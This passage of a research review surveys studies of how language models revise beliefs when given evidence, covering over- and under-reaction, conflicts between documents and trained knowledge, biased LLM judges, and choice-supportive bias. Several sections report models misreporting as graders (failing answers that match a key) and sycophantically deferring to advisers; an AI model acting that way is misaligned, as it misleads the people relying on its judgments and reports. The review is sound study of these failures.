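When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 observations a weight of 58 to 67, whether these came as a record or a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Of three commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave a record.

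If this account is right, a belief that a model picks up from its context resists contrary evidence only as far as the model gives weight to the text supporting it. A model that seems to defend such a belief may simply be using a passage that it treats as informative. Even instructing models to keep a probability fixed whatever the observations did not reliably stop them from revising it. None of the six models tested on this revised the probability when asked about the next 100 coin tosses, but four did when asked about the next toss. Trained beliefs don't depend on text in the context, so they might behave differently, but the coin experiments did not test them.

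### Evidence that models react too little

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models against their own probabilities, so they did not need to know the true strength of the evidence. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." They divided the probability the model gave this sentence after a statement that the speaker's favourite author was Austen by the probability it gave the sentence after the same statement about Shakespeare. The logarithm of this likelihood ratio is the expected change in log-odds. They measured the actual change by comparing the model's odds of Austen against Shakespeare with and without the sentence in the context.

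They ran 6,460 such comparisons on models from five families. For each model, they calculated the correlation between expected and actual changes, which shows whether stronger evidence moves the model further. This correlation rose steadily with model size, and it correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. But the slope of actual against expected changes, which shows how large the updates are, was below 1 for every model, and the slopes they list range from 0.30 to 0.48. So larger models are better at telling strong evidence from weak, but even the model with the highest listed slope moved less than half as far as its own probabilities implied.

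Imran and colleagues do not know why, but they noticed that the slope was lower when the model assigned the evidence sentence a lower probability. Expectation-driven salience would predict this, but so would an effect of sentence length. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long sentence is nearly always less probable than a short one, regardless of how surprising its meaning is. The models were also fairly small, with at most about 15 billion parameters, and none had been trained as a chatbot.

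In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two newer models gave their own numerical priors and likelihoods, and then a posterior. Their posteriors fell slightly short of what Bayes' rule implied, but were closer to it than most people's. However, many of one model's answers were just under a Bayesian value of almost 100%, which left almost no room to err upward.

Updating can also weaken during a long interaction. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play a repeated game against an opponent following one of two known strategies, so each of the opponent's moves was evidence of known strength. The researchers asked the models which opponent they faced, and also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the answer from a model's internal activations.

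The beliefs read from Llama 3.1 70B's activations moved by about the right amount early in the game, but too little later on. By round 10, the correlation between the models' internal updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. In the early rounds, the models' stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less well than their internal ones, and the stated beliefs also got worse as the game went on. Sobotka and colleagues found that pushing the activations along the probe's direction had only a limited effect on how the models played, so it is unclear how closely the internal measure relates to the models' behaviour.

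### Evidence that models react too much

In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) describe a system that searches datasets for surprising results, measuring surprise by how much a result changes a language model's belief. In a February 2026 update, they tested whether the model could combine its prior with new evidence unaided. They repeatedly asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether health is a strong predictor of lifespan, and its answers gave a prior of 0.96. When they put 25 supporting and 25 contradicting facts in the prompt, its belief dropped to 0.51. They concluded that the model had ignored its prior completely, and suggested that instruction-following training was the likely cause.

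In the log-odds formula from the previous section, 25 equally strong facts on each side should cancel out, leaving the belief at 0.96. The drop to 0.51 means that the prior got almost no weight. But a perfect reader might not have stayed at 0.96, because the claim was that health is a *strong* predictor, and learning that half of the relevant facts point the other way is a reason to doubt that. Agarwal and colleagues preferred a posterior of 0.74, but their method pools the model's answers from before and after the facts, which is close to averaging 0.96 and 0.51. The system's standard prompt also includes an instruction to judge "based on the available evidence from prior experiments". If they used that prompt here, the model may have set aside its own knowledge because it was told to. The result comes from one claim and one model, so it is best treated as a warning that a strong prior can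 vanish.

A more systematic study, *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose which experiments to run in seven searches for the best protein, material or reaction conditions. The models saw the results of each round before choosing again. Another model read their written reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option was to be part of the best candidate.

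One of the study's two measures was the slope that He and colleagues introduced, which is positive if beliefs drift towards what the model already favoured. The other was excess movement, which is how far beliefs move minus how much uncertainty falls. In the usual version, movement is the square of each change in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a Bayesian reader, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. In the earlier example, where a reader at 0.75 sees the result of a test that is right two times in three, both average 0.016. A reader whose beliefs swing back and forth without settling has positive excess movement.

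The models over-reacted in every round on both measures. They still did so when Akke and colleagues corrected for random error in measuring the beliefs, and also when the chemicals' names were replaced with unrelated words such as "birch" and "Lamborghini" so that knowledge of chemistry couldn't help. Beliefs moved about three times as far in the first update as in later ones, which suggests that the first results overwrote much of the models' prior.

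Akke and colleagues say that this rules out entrenchment in the settings they studied. Their finding need not contradict He and colleagues, who found entrenchment in tasks such as forecasting and reviewing papers, where models reason at length with little new data. The biochemistry models also kept choosing experiments similar to those already listed in their context. When the researchers removed the list and gave the models access to the data only through a statistical tool, the models chose more varied experiments. This fits the idea that models rely heavily on whatever text is in their context.

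*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using real biological results. Models were shown up to 16 related findings and judged hypotheses such as whether a drug lowers a gene's activity in a certain type of cell. The researchers knew which hypotheses were true, so they could check whether the updates were the right size. If a finding makes a model double its odds on a hypothesis, the odds that such hypotheses are true should be twice those for similar hypotheses where the model barely moved. Every model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, changed its odds more than the outcomes justified. The worst was a version of Qwen3 that answered without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large. Training it to state accurate probabilities nearly removed the problem.

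### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Imran and colleagues plotted the models' updates against the expected updates, so a slope below 1 meant under-reaction. Igoe and colleagues plotted outcomes against the models' updates, so a slope below 1 meant over-reaction. Random error in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens the line in both cases, so it can make models appear to under-react by the first method and over-react by the second. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this error exaggerates their finding, but it can't explain all of it, because a version of their trained model that answers without random sampling still over-reacted.

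According to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, as if they perceived its strength only vaguely. Llama-3.1-70B seems to have an extreme form of this problem. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had it estimate an opponent's poker hand. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their size was almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06. Its beliefs also stayed slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the opponent's betting implied, and it gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Ilanyan and Jain call this inertia, a slightly odd term given that the model updated too much at every step.

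A model that shifts its belief by nearly the same amount whether evidence is weak or strong will over-react in a study that uses weak evidence and may under-react in one that uses strong evidence. It could also wrongly appear to have confirmation bias. If it reads a weak document supporting its belief and a strong one opposing it, it will move about equally far in each direction. An experimenter who assumed that the model can distinguish weak evidence from strong would conclude that it had discounted the opposing document.

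Training may explain some of the remaining differences. The models that under-reacted in Imran and colleagues' test had been trained only to predict text, while the clearest over-reaction comes from models trained to follow instructions and use what the user gives them. Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip test only hints at an effect of training. Of the three models compared in both versions, earlier flips lost influence faster in the instruction-trained version for two and more slowly for the third. The kind of evidence may matter too. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found in *From Evidence to Belief* that models' confidence responded to true evidence much as Bayesian theory requires, but not to other kinds of evidence.

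Reasoning before answering corrected the weights in the coin experiments, but the biochemistry models also reasoned at length and still over-reacted. This is probably because coin flips can be counted. Once a model has written "41 heads out of 64", only arithmetic remains. A chemistry result doesn't come with such a number, so the model must still judge how much the result should count, and it can misjudge this even when it writes out its reasoning.

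Models sometimes perform better when their updates depart from Bayes' rule. In *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues compared several ways of getting a model to take evidence into account. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, but others that departed further from Bayes' rule often performed better on the task, which suggests that the models' own probabilities describe the world poorly. If a model overestimates the strength of a piece of evidence, updating by less than its own likelihood ratio implies may bring it closer to the truth.

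## Evidence for and against what the model learned in training

The closest parallel to the 1979 death penalty experiment is a model reading documents for and against a belief it learned in training. A model reading about an unfamiliar coin has no such belief. Researchers have measured whether the model agrees with a document's conclusion, how highly it rates the document, and how far the document changes its answer. Agreement and rating are separate measures because a fair reader can think an essay is wrong and still call it well written.

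### Documents that contradict the model

The results of early experiments depended heavily on how researchers wrote the contradicting document. Some researchers only replaced a name, which could produce a text about the Washington Monument that gave London as the capital of the United States. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared such edits with coherent passages that ChatGPT wrote from scratch to support a rival answer. Models often ignored the edited texts but mostly accepted ChatGPT's passages. When GPT-4 read two passages supporting the rival answer and none supporting its own, it kept its own answer only 9% of the time on questions such as who produced a film.

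Xie and colleagues then showed each model one passage supporting its answer, which the model had written earlier to explain that answer, and one passage against it. GPT-4 kept its answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT 43%, a pattern the researchers called a strong confirmation bias. But equally strong passages on each side should leave a reader's confidence unchanged, so a reader who starts 90% sure of an answer should still pick it every time. By that standard, GPT-4 gave up its answer too often. The models' starting confidence is unknown, because the researchers checked only that each model repeated its answer after reading its own passage, not how sure it was beforehand.

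Adding a second passage to each side gives a better hint that a model weighs the two sides unequally, because the addition shouldn't change an unbiased reader's answers. On the same kind of questions, ChatGPT went from keeping its answer 43% of the time to 63%, and GPT-4 went from 65% to 75%. But the larger sets of passages included human-written text from Wikipedia, so the two sides may not have been equally strong. On a second set of questions, which needed several steps of reasoning, neither model's rate changed by more than about a percentage point.

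*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether models can tell accurate documents from inaccurate ones. The researchers took 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and altered the answer in the source document by varying amounts. A dose might be multiplied by 1.2 or by ten, and "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". When the model was right and the document wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the document was right and the model wrong, both adopted its answer about 90% of the time.

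A wrong document had less influence when it was less plausible or when the model was more confident in its own answer. For every ten-point rise in the probability of that answer, the rate at which the model followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points. In one example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, was 20 mg. It changed its answer to match a document giving the correct dose, 30 mg, and one giving 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 3 or 300 mg.

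A sensible reader would behave the same way, because a document that gives ten times the usual dose probably contains a misprint. Even the 61% is not clearly a fault, because GPT-4o answered only 47% of the questions correctly without a document, and the prompt told it to use the retrieved text. Wu and colleagues showed that it could still have done better. They ranked the model's confidence in each answer it gave without a document against its other answers without one, did the same for its answers with a document, and kept whichever answer to each question ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%, so its confidence contained information about when to trust the document that it had not used when answering.

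ClashEval cannot show belief-consistent weighing, because it only measures how models respond to documents that contradict them, not to equally strong ones that agree.

### The same sentence under different instructions

Newer models follow a lone document even more readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films and books. In the first condition, a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director, appeared above the question. In the second, the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn, and the false sentence was then presented as a new source that disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

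| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies seemed to contradict each other because they mixed up these three situations. With a single document, its coherence matters most. When the model's own answer is also under consideration, how well the model learned the fact matters more. Instructions about which source to use can override both factors.

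The last column casts doubt on whether the first one measures changes of belief. Claude gave the false answer almost every time when the sentence stood alone, but almost never when the prompt kept the sentence and told it to rely on its own knowledge. The model may treat a sentence followed by a question as a reading exercise and report what the text contains. If so, much of the apparent open-mindedness in this kind of experiment comes from the model guessing what the user is asking for. The last column doesn't show careful weighing either, since the prompt told the models to disregard the document.

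The middle column shows more resistance, which mostly rises with how well known the fact is. Claude gave up its answer on 95% of the obscure questions but 72% of the famous ones. Any reader with a firmer prior would also switch less often. Llama also kept its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. In a variant where the prompt only restated its earlier answer, it switched on 57% of the questions it had got right and 83% of those it had got wrong. Some of the sentences it rejected were absurd, such as one that made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

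### Grading against an answer key

A model that distrusts the evidence has a good reason to keep its answer, but distrust should not matter in a task where the truth of the claim is irrelevant, as can be the case in grading. Researchers often use one language model to judge another's answers, giving it the question, a reference answer and the answer to grade. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answer with a wrong one. If the reference answer to a question about the best goalkeeper is changed from "Gianluigi Buffon" to "Joyce John II", the judge should pass "Joyce John II" and fail "Gianluigi Buffon".

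When the reference answers were replaced at random, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading answers to science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what a judge would score by failing every answer. Across the judges, the typical error was to reject an answer that matched the reference. A judge's accuracy barely changed when the new reference matched its own mistaken belief, so the judges could grade against an incorrect reference as long as they agreed with it.

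GPT-5 did much better, losing at most 2.8 points of accuracy on each of the four question sets. Written reasoning helped GPT-4o when the wrong reference was plausible, but it reduced accuracy on three of the four sets when the reference was random. On science questions with random references, the loss grew from 49 to 66 points. Lee and colleagues think that reasoning gives the judge's own beliefs more influence when they clash sharply with the reference.

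A judge might reasonably object to an absurd answer key, since the person who set the task would probably want to know about it. But it would still be wrong for the judge to report that an answer doesn't match the key when it does.

### Rating arguments the model agrees with

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, used a task closer to the one Lord, Ross and Lepper gave their students. They had 15 models rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how persuasive a text was. Their dataset contains 27,756 arguments on 1,263 claims, with matched arguments for opposing positions. The claims include matters of opinion, misinformation, and harmful claims such as stereotypes about a social group.

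The simplest comparison is between a one-sentence assertion and its negation. The judge gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, praising the second sentence's "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although it offers no evidence. Human raters gave both sentences a 1. For harmful claims, the negated version scored higher by an average of 0.78 points with Qwen3-4B, the smallest gap, and 2.56 with Aya-Expanse-8B, the largest. For misinformation, the average gap reached 3.4 points in one model. A bare assertion that the model agreed with could score 6 or 7, while a well-written argument for the other side scored 1 or 2.

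Zahraei and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt, including one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None removed the bias on harmful claims or misinformation, and the instruction to set agreement aside made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions.

They also tested essays and debates in which the two sides had the same structure and differed only in position. For harmful claims, the table shows how many points higher four of the models scored the acceptable side than the opposing side.

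| Model | One-sentence claims | Well-written essays | Debate speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

The four models look similar on single sentences but differ greatly on essays. A single sentence has no rhetoric to assess, so a judge asked how persuasive it is may fall back on whether it is true. The single-sentence test overstates the problem for Llama, whose gap nearly disappears on essays, and understates it for Gemma and GPT-4o-mini.

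When models explained high scores for bare assertions, they seldom invented evidence. In 88% of these cases, the model said that the sentence offered no evidence but gave it a high score anyway, typically because the claim was generally accepted as true. In another 11%, it appealed vaguely to scientific consensus, and in 1% it cited specific studies that the sentence did not mention. Asking for explicit reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions. In the worst case, when OLMo judged debates, the gap grew from 0.36 to 2.86 points, and the reasoning cited factual accuracy instead of rhetoric.

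The judges could be right to favour true claims if such claims are usually better argued, because truth would then be a reasonable sign of quality. To test whether this explains their ratings, Zahraei and colleagues invented a man called Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts. They trained one copy of OLMo-3-7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 documents criticizing him, then compared the ratings with those from before the training.

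After the praise, the model's scores rose by about 1.2 points on average for simple positive statements about Anvik and fell by about 1.1 for stronger arguments against him. After the criticism, scores rose by 1.3 points for simple negative statements and fell by 1.7 for positive ones. Individual scores moved much more. "Soriel Anvik is smart" went from 1 to 6 after the praise, and "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" went from 7 to 1 after the criticism. These two similar statements started six points apart, which suggests that single ratings are noisy and the averages are more reliable.

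This experiment is the best evidence in this section that trained beliefs bias a model's ratings. The researchers chose the belief, the effect reversed when they reversed the belief, and nothing about the real world could justify either result. However, they trained the model on the critical documents an extreme 500 times, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence of how strongly beliefs formed in ordinary training bias ratings.

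It is less clear which explanation the experiment supports. OLMo had no evident reason to want Anvik to be smart, so the bias can arise without anything like a motive. That favours expectation over motive as the explanation. But the training made statements of praise both more familiar as text and more believable, and either change could have raised the scores.

Another result suggests that agreement doesn't fully explain the ratings. Gemma-2-9B gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" a 7 and the same sentence about white people a 1, on the grounds that it "perpetuates racism". Gemma surely doesn't believe that white people should be barred from owning property. The low score more likely comes from the sentence's resemblance to racist text, which safety training teaches models to reject. That would be closer to avoiding an unwelcome kind of statement than to disbelieving it.

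The gap also varies with the stage of training. In Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage, the gap for misinformation was 2.44 points after training on example answers, 3.29 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 3.14 after a final round of reinforcement learning. The second stage might strengthen the model's beliefs or its reluctance to say anything good about false claims, but these figures don't show which.

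Most of the 15 models were small. Stronger models may be better at rating arguments they disagree with, since GPT-5 had little trouble grading against a wrong answer key. But checking whether an answer matches a key takes much less restraint than praising a good essay that argues for a false conclusion.

In the same study, when models checked facts against a document that supported a piece of misinformation, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B overrode the document about 90% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 39% and OLMo-3-7B 19%. Zahraei and colleagues count this as the same prejudice, but it is easier to defend. A reader who knows that bleach does not cure COVID-19 should doubt a document that claims it does, however official it looks. Overriding the document is a mistake only if the task was to report what it contains.

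### Arguments on contested issues

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models for their positions on issues with no agreed answer. They took 107 issues from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, including gun control, school uniforms and whether golf is a sport. They asked first without any arguments, then with human-written arguments that were all on one side, split three to one, or balanced. Five models answered on every issue and the other four only on the ten most divisive. Each question had six neutral wordings to avoid leading the models.

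The models often started with strong positions. In 39% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side in at least 95% of its answers when shown no arguments. Arguments still changed the models' answers, usually in the intended direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on taking down historic statues. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97% of the time after reading only arguments against it.

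A single dissenting argument could also have a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, after reading only arguments against it. With three arguments against and one in favour, it did so 6.7% of the time. If the model favoured the law to begin with, this resembles what Xie and colleagues saw, where models gave up an answer when all the evidence was against it but returned to it once they had some support. The same explanation, which doesn't require bias, also applies here, since a fairly strong prior can outweigh a margin of two arguments but not one of four or five.

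Shifts away from the side being argued for were rare and small. One-sided arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12 points more favourable to a ban, but the model shifted the wrong way on only three issues, by an average of 6 points. Claude Opus 4 had 26 such shifts, mainly because it often refused to take a position until it was given arguments. When a model mostly refuses at first, arguments for one side can lead it to start answering, and some of the new answers will support the other side.

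So models resemble the people in Guess and Coppock's experiments, who changed their views in the direction of the evidence whichever side they were on. This does not show that the models weighed both sides equally, because the arguments varied in strength and many of the starting positions were already near 0 or 100%. The models may even be wrong to move so much. The arguments come from a well-known public website, so most of them were probably in the training data, and a model that had already taken an argument into account would have no reason to change position on seeing it again.

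The benchmark's overall score for open-mindedness doesn't help answer this question. It counts a change only when the model's most common answer flips, and it gives the most weight to flips caused by balanced arguments. An unbiased reader with a clear opinion should rarely flip after reading balanced arguments, so it would get a low score.

### Who the evidence comes from

If models resist contrary evidence because they sensibly distrust it, their resistance should depend on the quality of the source. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) studied this using real web pages that gave conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored whether it had scientific references or a neutral tone. Triedman and Shmatikov object that the questions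 were not neutrally worded, which may have swayed the answers. If the finding holds, models judge a document more by what it claims than by how well it supports the claim. Tests of bias would then also need equally relevant passages on both sides. Xie and colleagues used the models' own answers to the question as the supporting passages, so those passages were probably as relevant as a text can be.

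Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied the source and the evidence separately. Four models gave their opinion of 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a claim contradicting its own opinion, and the researchers presented that claim as coming from one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. They also attached one of four kinds of evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people with no control group to a randomized trial of 8,200. They numbered the sources and the kinds of evidence from 1 to 4 and calculated

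trust elasticity = movement towards the new claim / (source level × evidence level)

On clearly false claims, such as that childhood vaccines cause autism, average scores ranged from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama-3.3-70B. They were mostly higher for exaggerated claims and for reasonable claims stated in absolute terms, reaching 0.73 for Llama on the latter. Distrust of the evidence explains this well, because a model may reasonably doubt a report that the WHO has endorsed a link between vaccines and autism.

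The scores can mislead because they divide the change in opinion by the combined strength of the source and evidence. A model that moves two points whatever it reads scores 2 for the weakest combination but only 0.125 for the strongest, so it looks far more open to weak evidence. Grok-3 behaved somewhat like this on some topics. It moved two points whether an anonymous Reddit user cited the tiny pilot study or the large trial, so the quality of the evidence didn't affect how far it moved. A score near zero can also come from a real change of opinion under strong evidence.

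Five of the 48 average updates, one for each model and topic, went the wrong way, and the most negative was −0.16. The wording of the evidence offers a simpler explanation than a backfire effect. Two of the five come from the claim that walking more than 7,500 steps a day brings no extra benefit. For that claim, the trial establishes "a direct causal link" between the extra steps and the risk of dying from heart disease, without specifying whether the steps raise or lower the risk. The formula also assumes that a model starting from a neutral opinion should move towards agreement, even if the new claim points the other way.

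## Evidence after the model has given an answer

A model can also form a belief during a conversation by answering a question, and then read evidence about that answer. Of two detailed studies of this situation, one found that models give too much weight to evidence against their answer, while the other found that nearly all models show confirmation bias. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used different kinds of evidence and scored the replies differently.

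### Advice about a first answer

The first study, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave the answer and accuracy of an adviser, described as another language model. The researchers had made up the adviser, so they could set both its answer and its accuracy, which ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. The adviser agreed with the model, disagreed, or had its answer replaced by "xx". The model then gave a final answer.

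They also varied whether the model could see its own first answer. The second prompt showed that answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. They tested the main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, on 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026, but the figures here are from the preprint.

Unlike a person, a model retains no record of an answer once experimenters remove it from the context. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which a model had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so there was no secret choice to recover. When the researchers wrote a choice into the context, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

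Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it could not. The table breaks this down by type of advice. It also compares Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence implied by Bayes' rule, given Gemma's initial confidence and the adviser's accuracy.

| | Answer shown | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, adviser disagreed | 39.2% | 85.0% |
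| Changed its answer, no advice | 0% | about 12% |
| Changed its answer, adviser agreed | 0% | almost 0% |
| Excess confidence, adviser disagreed | +0.09 | −0.30 |
| Excess confidence, no advice | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| Excess confidence, adviser agreed | +0.09 | +0.05 |

The rows without advice show the effect of seeing the answer. Gemma was almost perfectly calibrated when its answer was hidden, but its confidence was 0.21 too high when the answer was visible, although it had learned nothing new. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma lost far too much confidence if its answer was hidden. If the answer was visible, the overconfidence from seeing it largely cancelled out this overreaction, so an experimenter who tested only that condition would have thought Gemma handled criticism quite well.

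Kumaran and colleagues call the effect of the visible answer a choice-supportive bias, psychologists' term for thinking better of an option because one has chosen it. They distinguish it from confirmation bias. In the log-odds formula used earlier, a choice-supportive bias adds a constant in favour of the chosen answer, while belief-consistent weighing changes b, the weight on the evidence. Gemma's confidence rose without any evidence, and when evidence arrived, the model gave more weight to the opposing side.

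When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser agreed, its confidence was above 0.9 in most trials, so it had little room to rise. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether seeing the answer increased the effect of agreeing advice. They say that models might still show a confirmation bias under other conditions.

Choice-supportive bias also appears outside this task. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models with tasks adapted from studies of human memory and evaluation (*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*). They found that models may judge options in ways that favour their initial choice. Kumaran (2026) makes a related argument about models' reported confidence in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

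### How far opposing advice overshoots

Kumaran and colleagues divided each change in Gemma's confidence by the change that Bayes' rule gives. With the first answer hidden, the ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.10 for agreeing advice. Gemma's confidence therefore changed far more than it should have after opposing advice, and by about the right amount after agreeing advice.

These ratios are undefined when the adviser is right 50% of the time, because such advice carries no information and the ideal change is zero. The preprint says that the ratios cover all accuracies, but doesn't explain how these trials were handled.

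A separate analysis shows that Gemma overreacted to worthless advice too. When an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, Gemma switched half the time if its initial confidence was 0.77, which amounts to giving the advice a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. With advisers who were right 60% and 70% of the time, it switched half the time at initial confidences of 0.92 and 0.96. A Bayesian reader would switch only if its initial confidence was below 0.60 and 0.70 respectively.

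The ratio also makes overreaction to agreeing advice hard to see, because confidence can't go above 100%. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and the adviser is 80% accurate. Under Bayes' rule, agreement should raise the model's confidence to 94% and disagreement should lower it to 50%. A model that became completely certain after agreement would have a ratio of only 1.42, while one whose confidence fell to zero after disagreement would have a ratio of 2.67.

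If the reported ratios applied exactly to this example, the model would end up at 95% after agreement and 3% after disagreement. In log-odds, these changes are 1.2 and 3.6 times as large as they should be, so the asymmetry is not just a result of measuring the changes in probability.

The result may still not reflect a special sensitivity to contrary evidence. In this example, the model ends up 95% sure of the adviser's answer when the adviser agrees and 97% sure of it when the adviser disagrees. A model that adopted the adviser's answer whatever it had thought before would produce nearly the same two ratios. The result therefore looks like surprise-driven attention but could come from deference. Gemma did not defer completely, however, since it was less likely to switch when it had been more confident.

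Larger and more capable models showed the same pattern. The ratios for opposing and agreeing advice were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. After opposing advice, GPT-4o changed its answer almost as often when it could see that answer (84% of the time) as when it couldn't (88%). OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed its answer in 18% of trials with the answer shown and 43% with it hidden. The researchers couldn't measure o1-preview's confidence, and all of these models are now old.

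Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human approval makes models too deferential, as it may also do when users press them to change an answer. They doubt that this sycophancy is the whole explanation, because they would expect it to inflate the effect of agreement too. But the model's starting confidence left limited room for agreement to raise it, which weakens that argument.

### Whose answer it was

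A model that keeps a visible answer might just be copying it. To test this, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a question it could always answer correctly, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answer. So it was looking at the question again, although it still kept the obviously wrong answer in about a quarter of trials.

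Another possible explanation is that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities and put 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes, so everything Gemma needed was in its context. Gemma still changed its mind less often when it could see its answer, 17.2% of the time compared with 33.2% when the answer was hidden.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when that answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. But the new prompt also listed the other model's accuracy as unknown, which is a reason to give that model's answer little weight.

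Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found a similar ownership effect in moral dilemmas. They asked eight models to rate 78 dilemmas from 1 to 7, then showed each model a different rating and said it was an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. Models adopted the planted rating more often when the prompt called it their own, though the effect was weaker in newer models. The planted ratings were made up, so the label could influence a model even with no real earlier choice behind it. Consistency may also matter more in dilemmas that have no right answer than in questions about latitude.

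In another experiment, Wang and Koch reminded models of their real ratings and gave them an argument for a different one. Models moved 30 to 50% of the way towards the argued rating when it was one or two points away, but only 7 to 24% when it was at least four points away. The quality of the arguments did not explain this difference. If models gave extra weight to surprising positions, we would expect them to move a larger share of the way towards distant ratings. The pattern did not carry over to a small set of factual questions.

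An earlier answer can also affect answers to other questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put either "Yes" or "No" in a model's first reply to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked something else about chess. He measured

effect = log-odds of "Yes" to the second question after "Yes" − the same log-odds after "No"

The two conversations differed by a single token, so that token must have caused any effect. In each of 22 open models, the first answer shifted internal activations in much the same direction, whatever the topic. When Armstrong removed that direction from a band of layers, at most 17% of the effect remained.

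This internal signal didn't have the same effect in every model. In one version of Qwen3-4B, changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) could reverse the effect. So a visible "Yes" does not always make the next "Yes" more likely. Some of the effect may also be reasonable, because whether chess is a sport is relevant to whether it is mainly a hobby.

### Rules about invented objects

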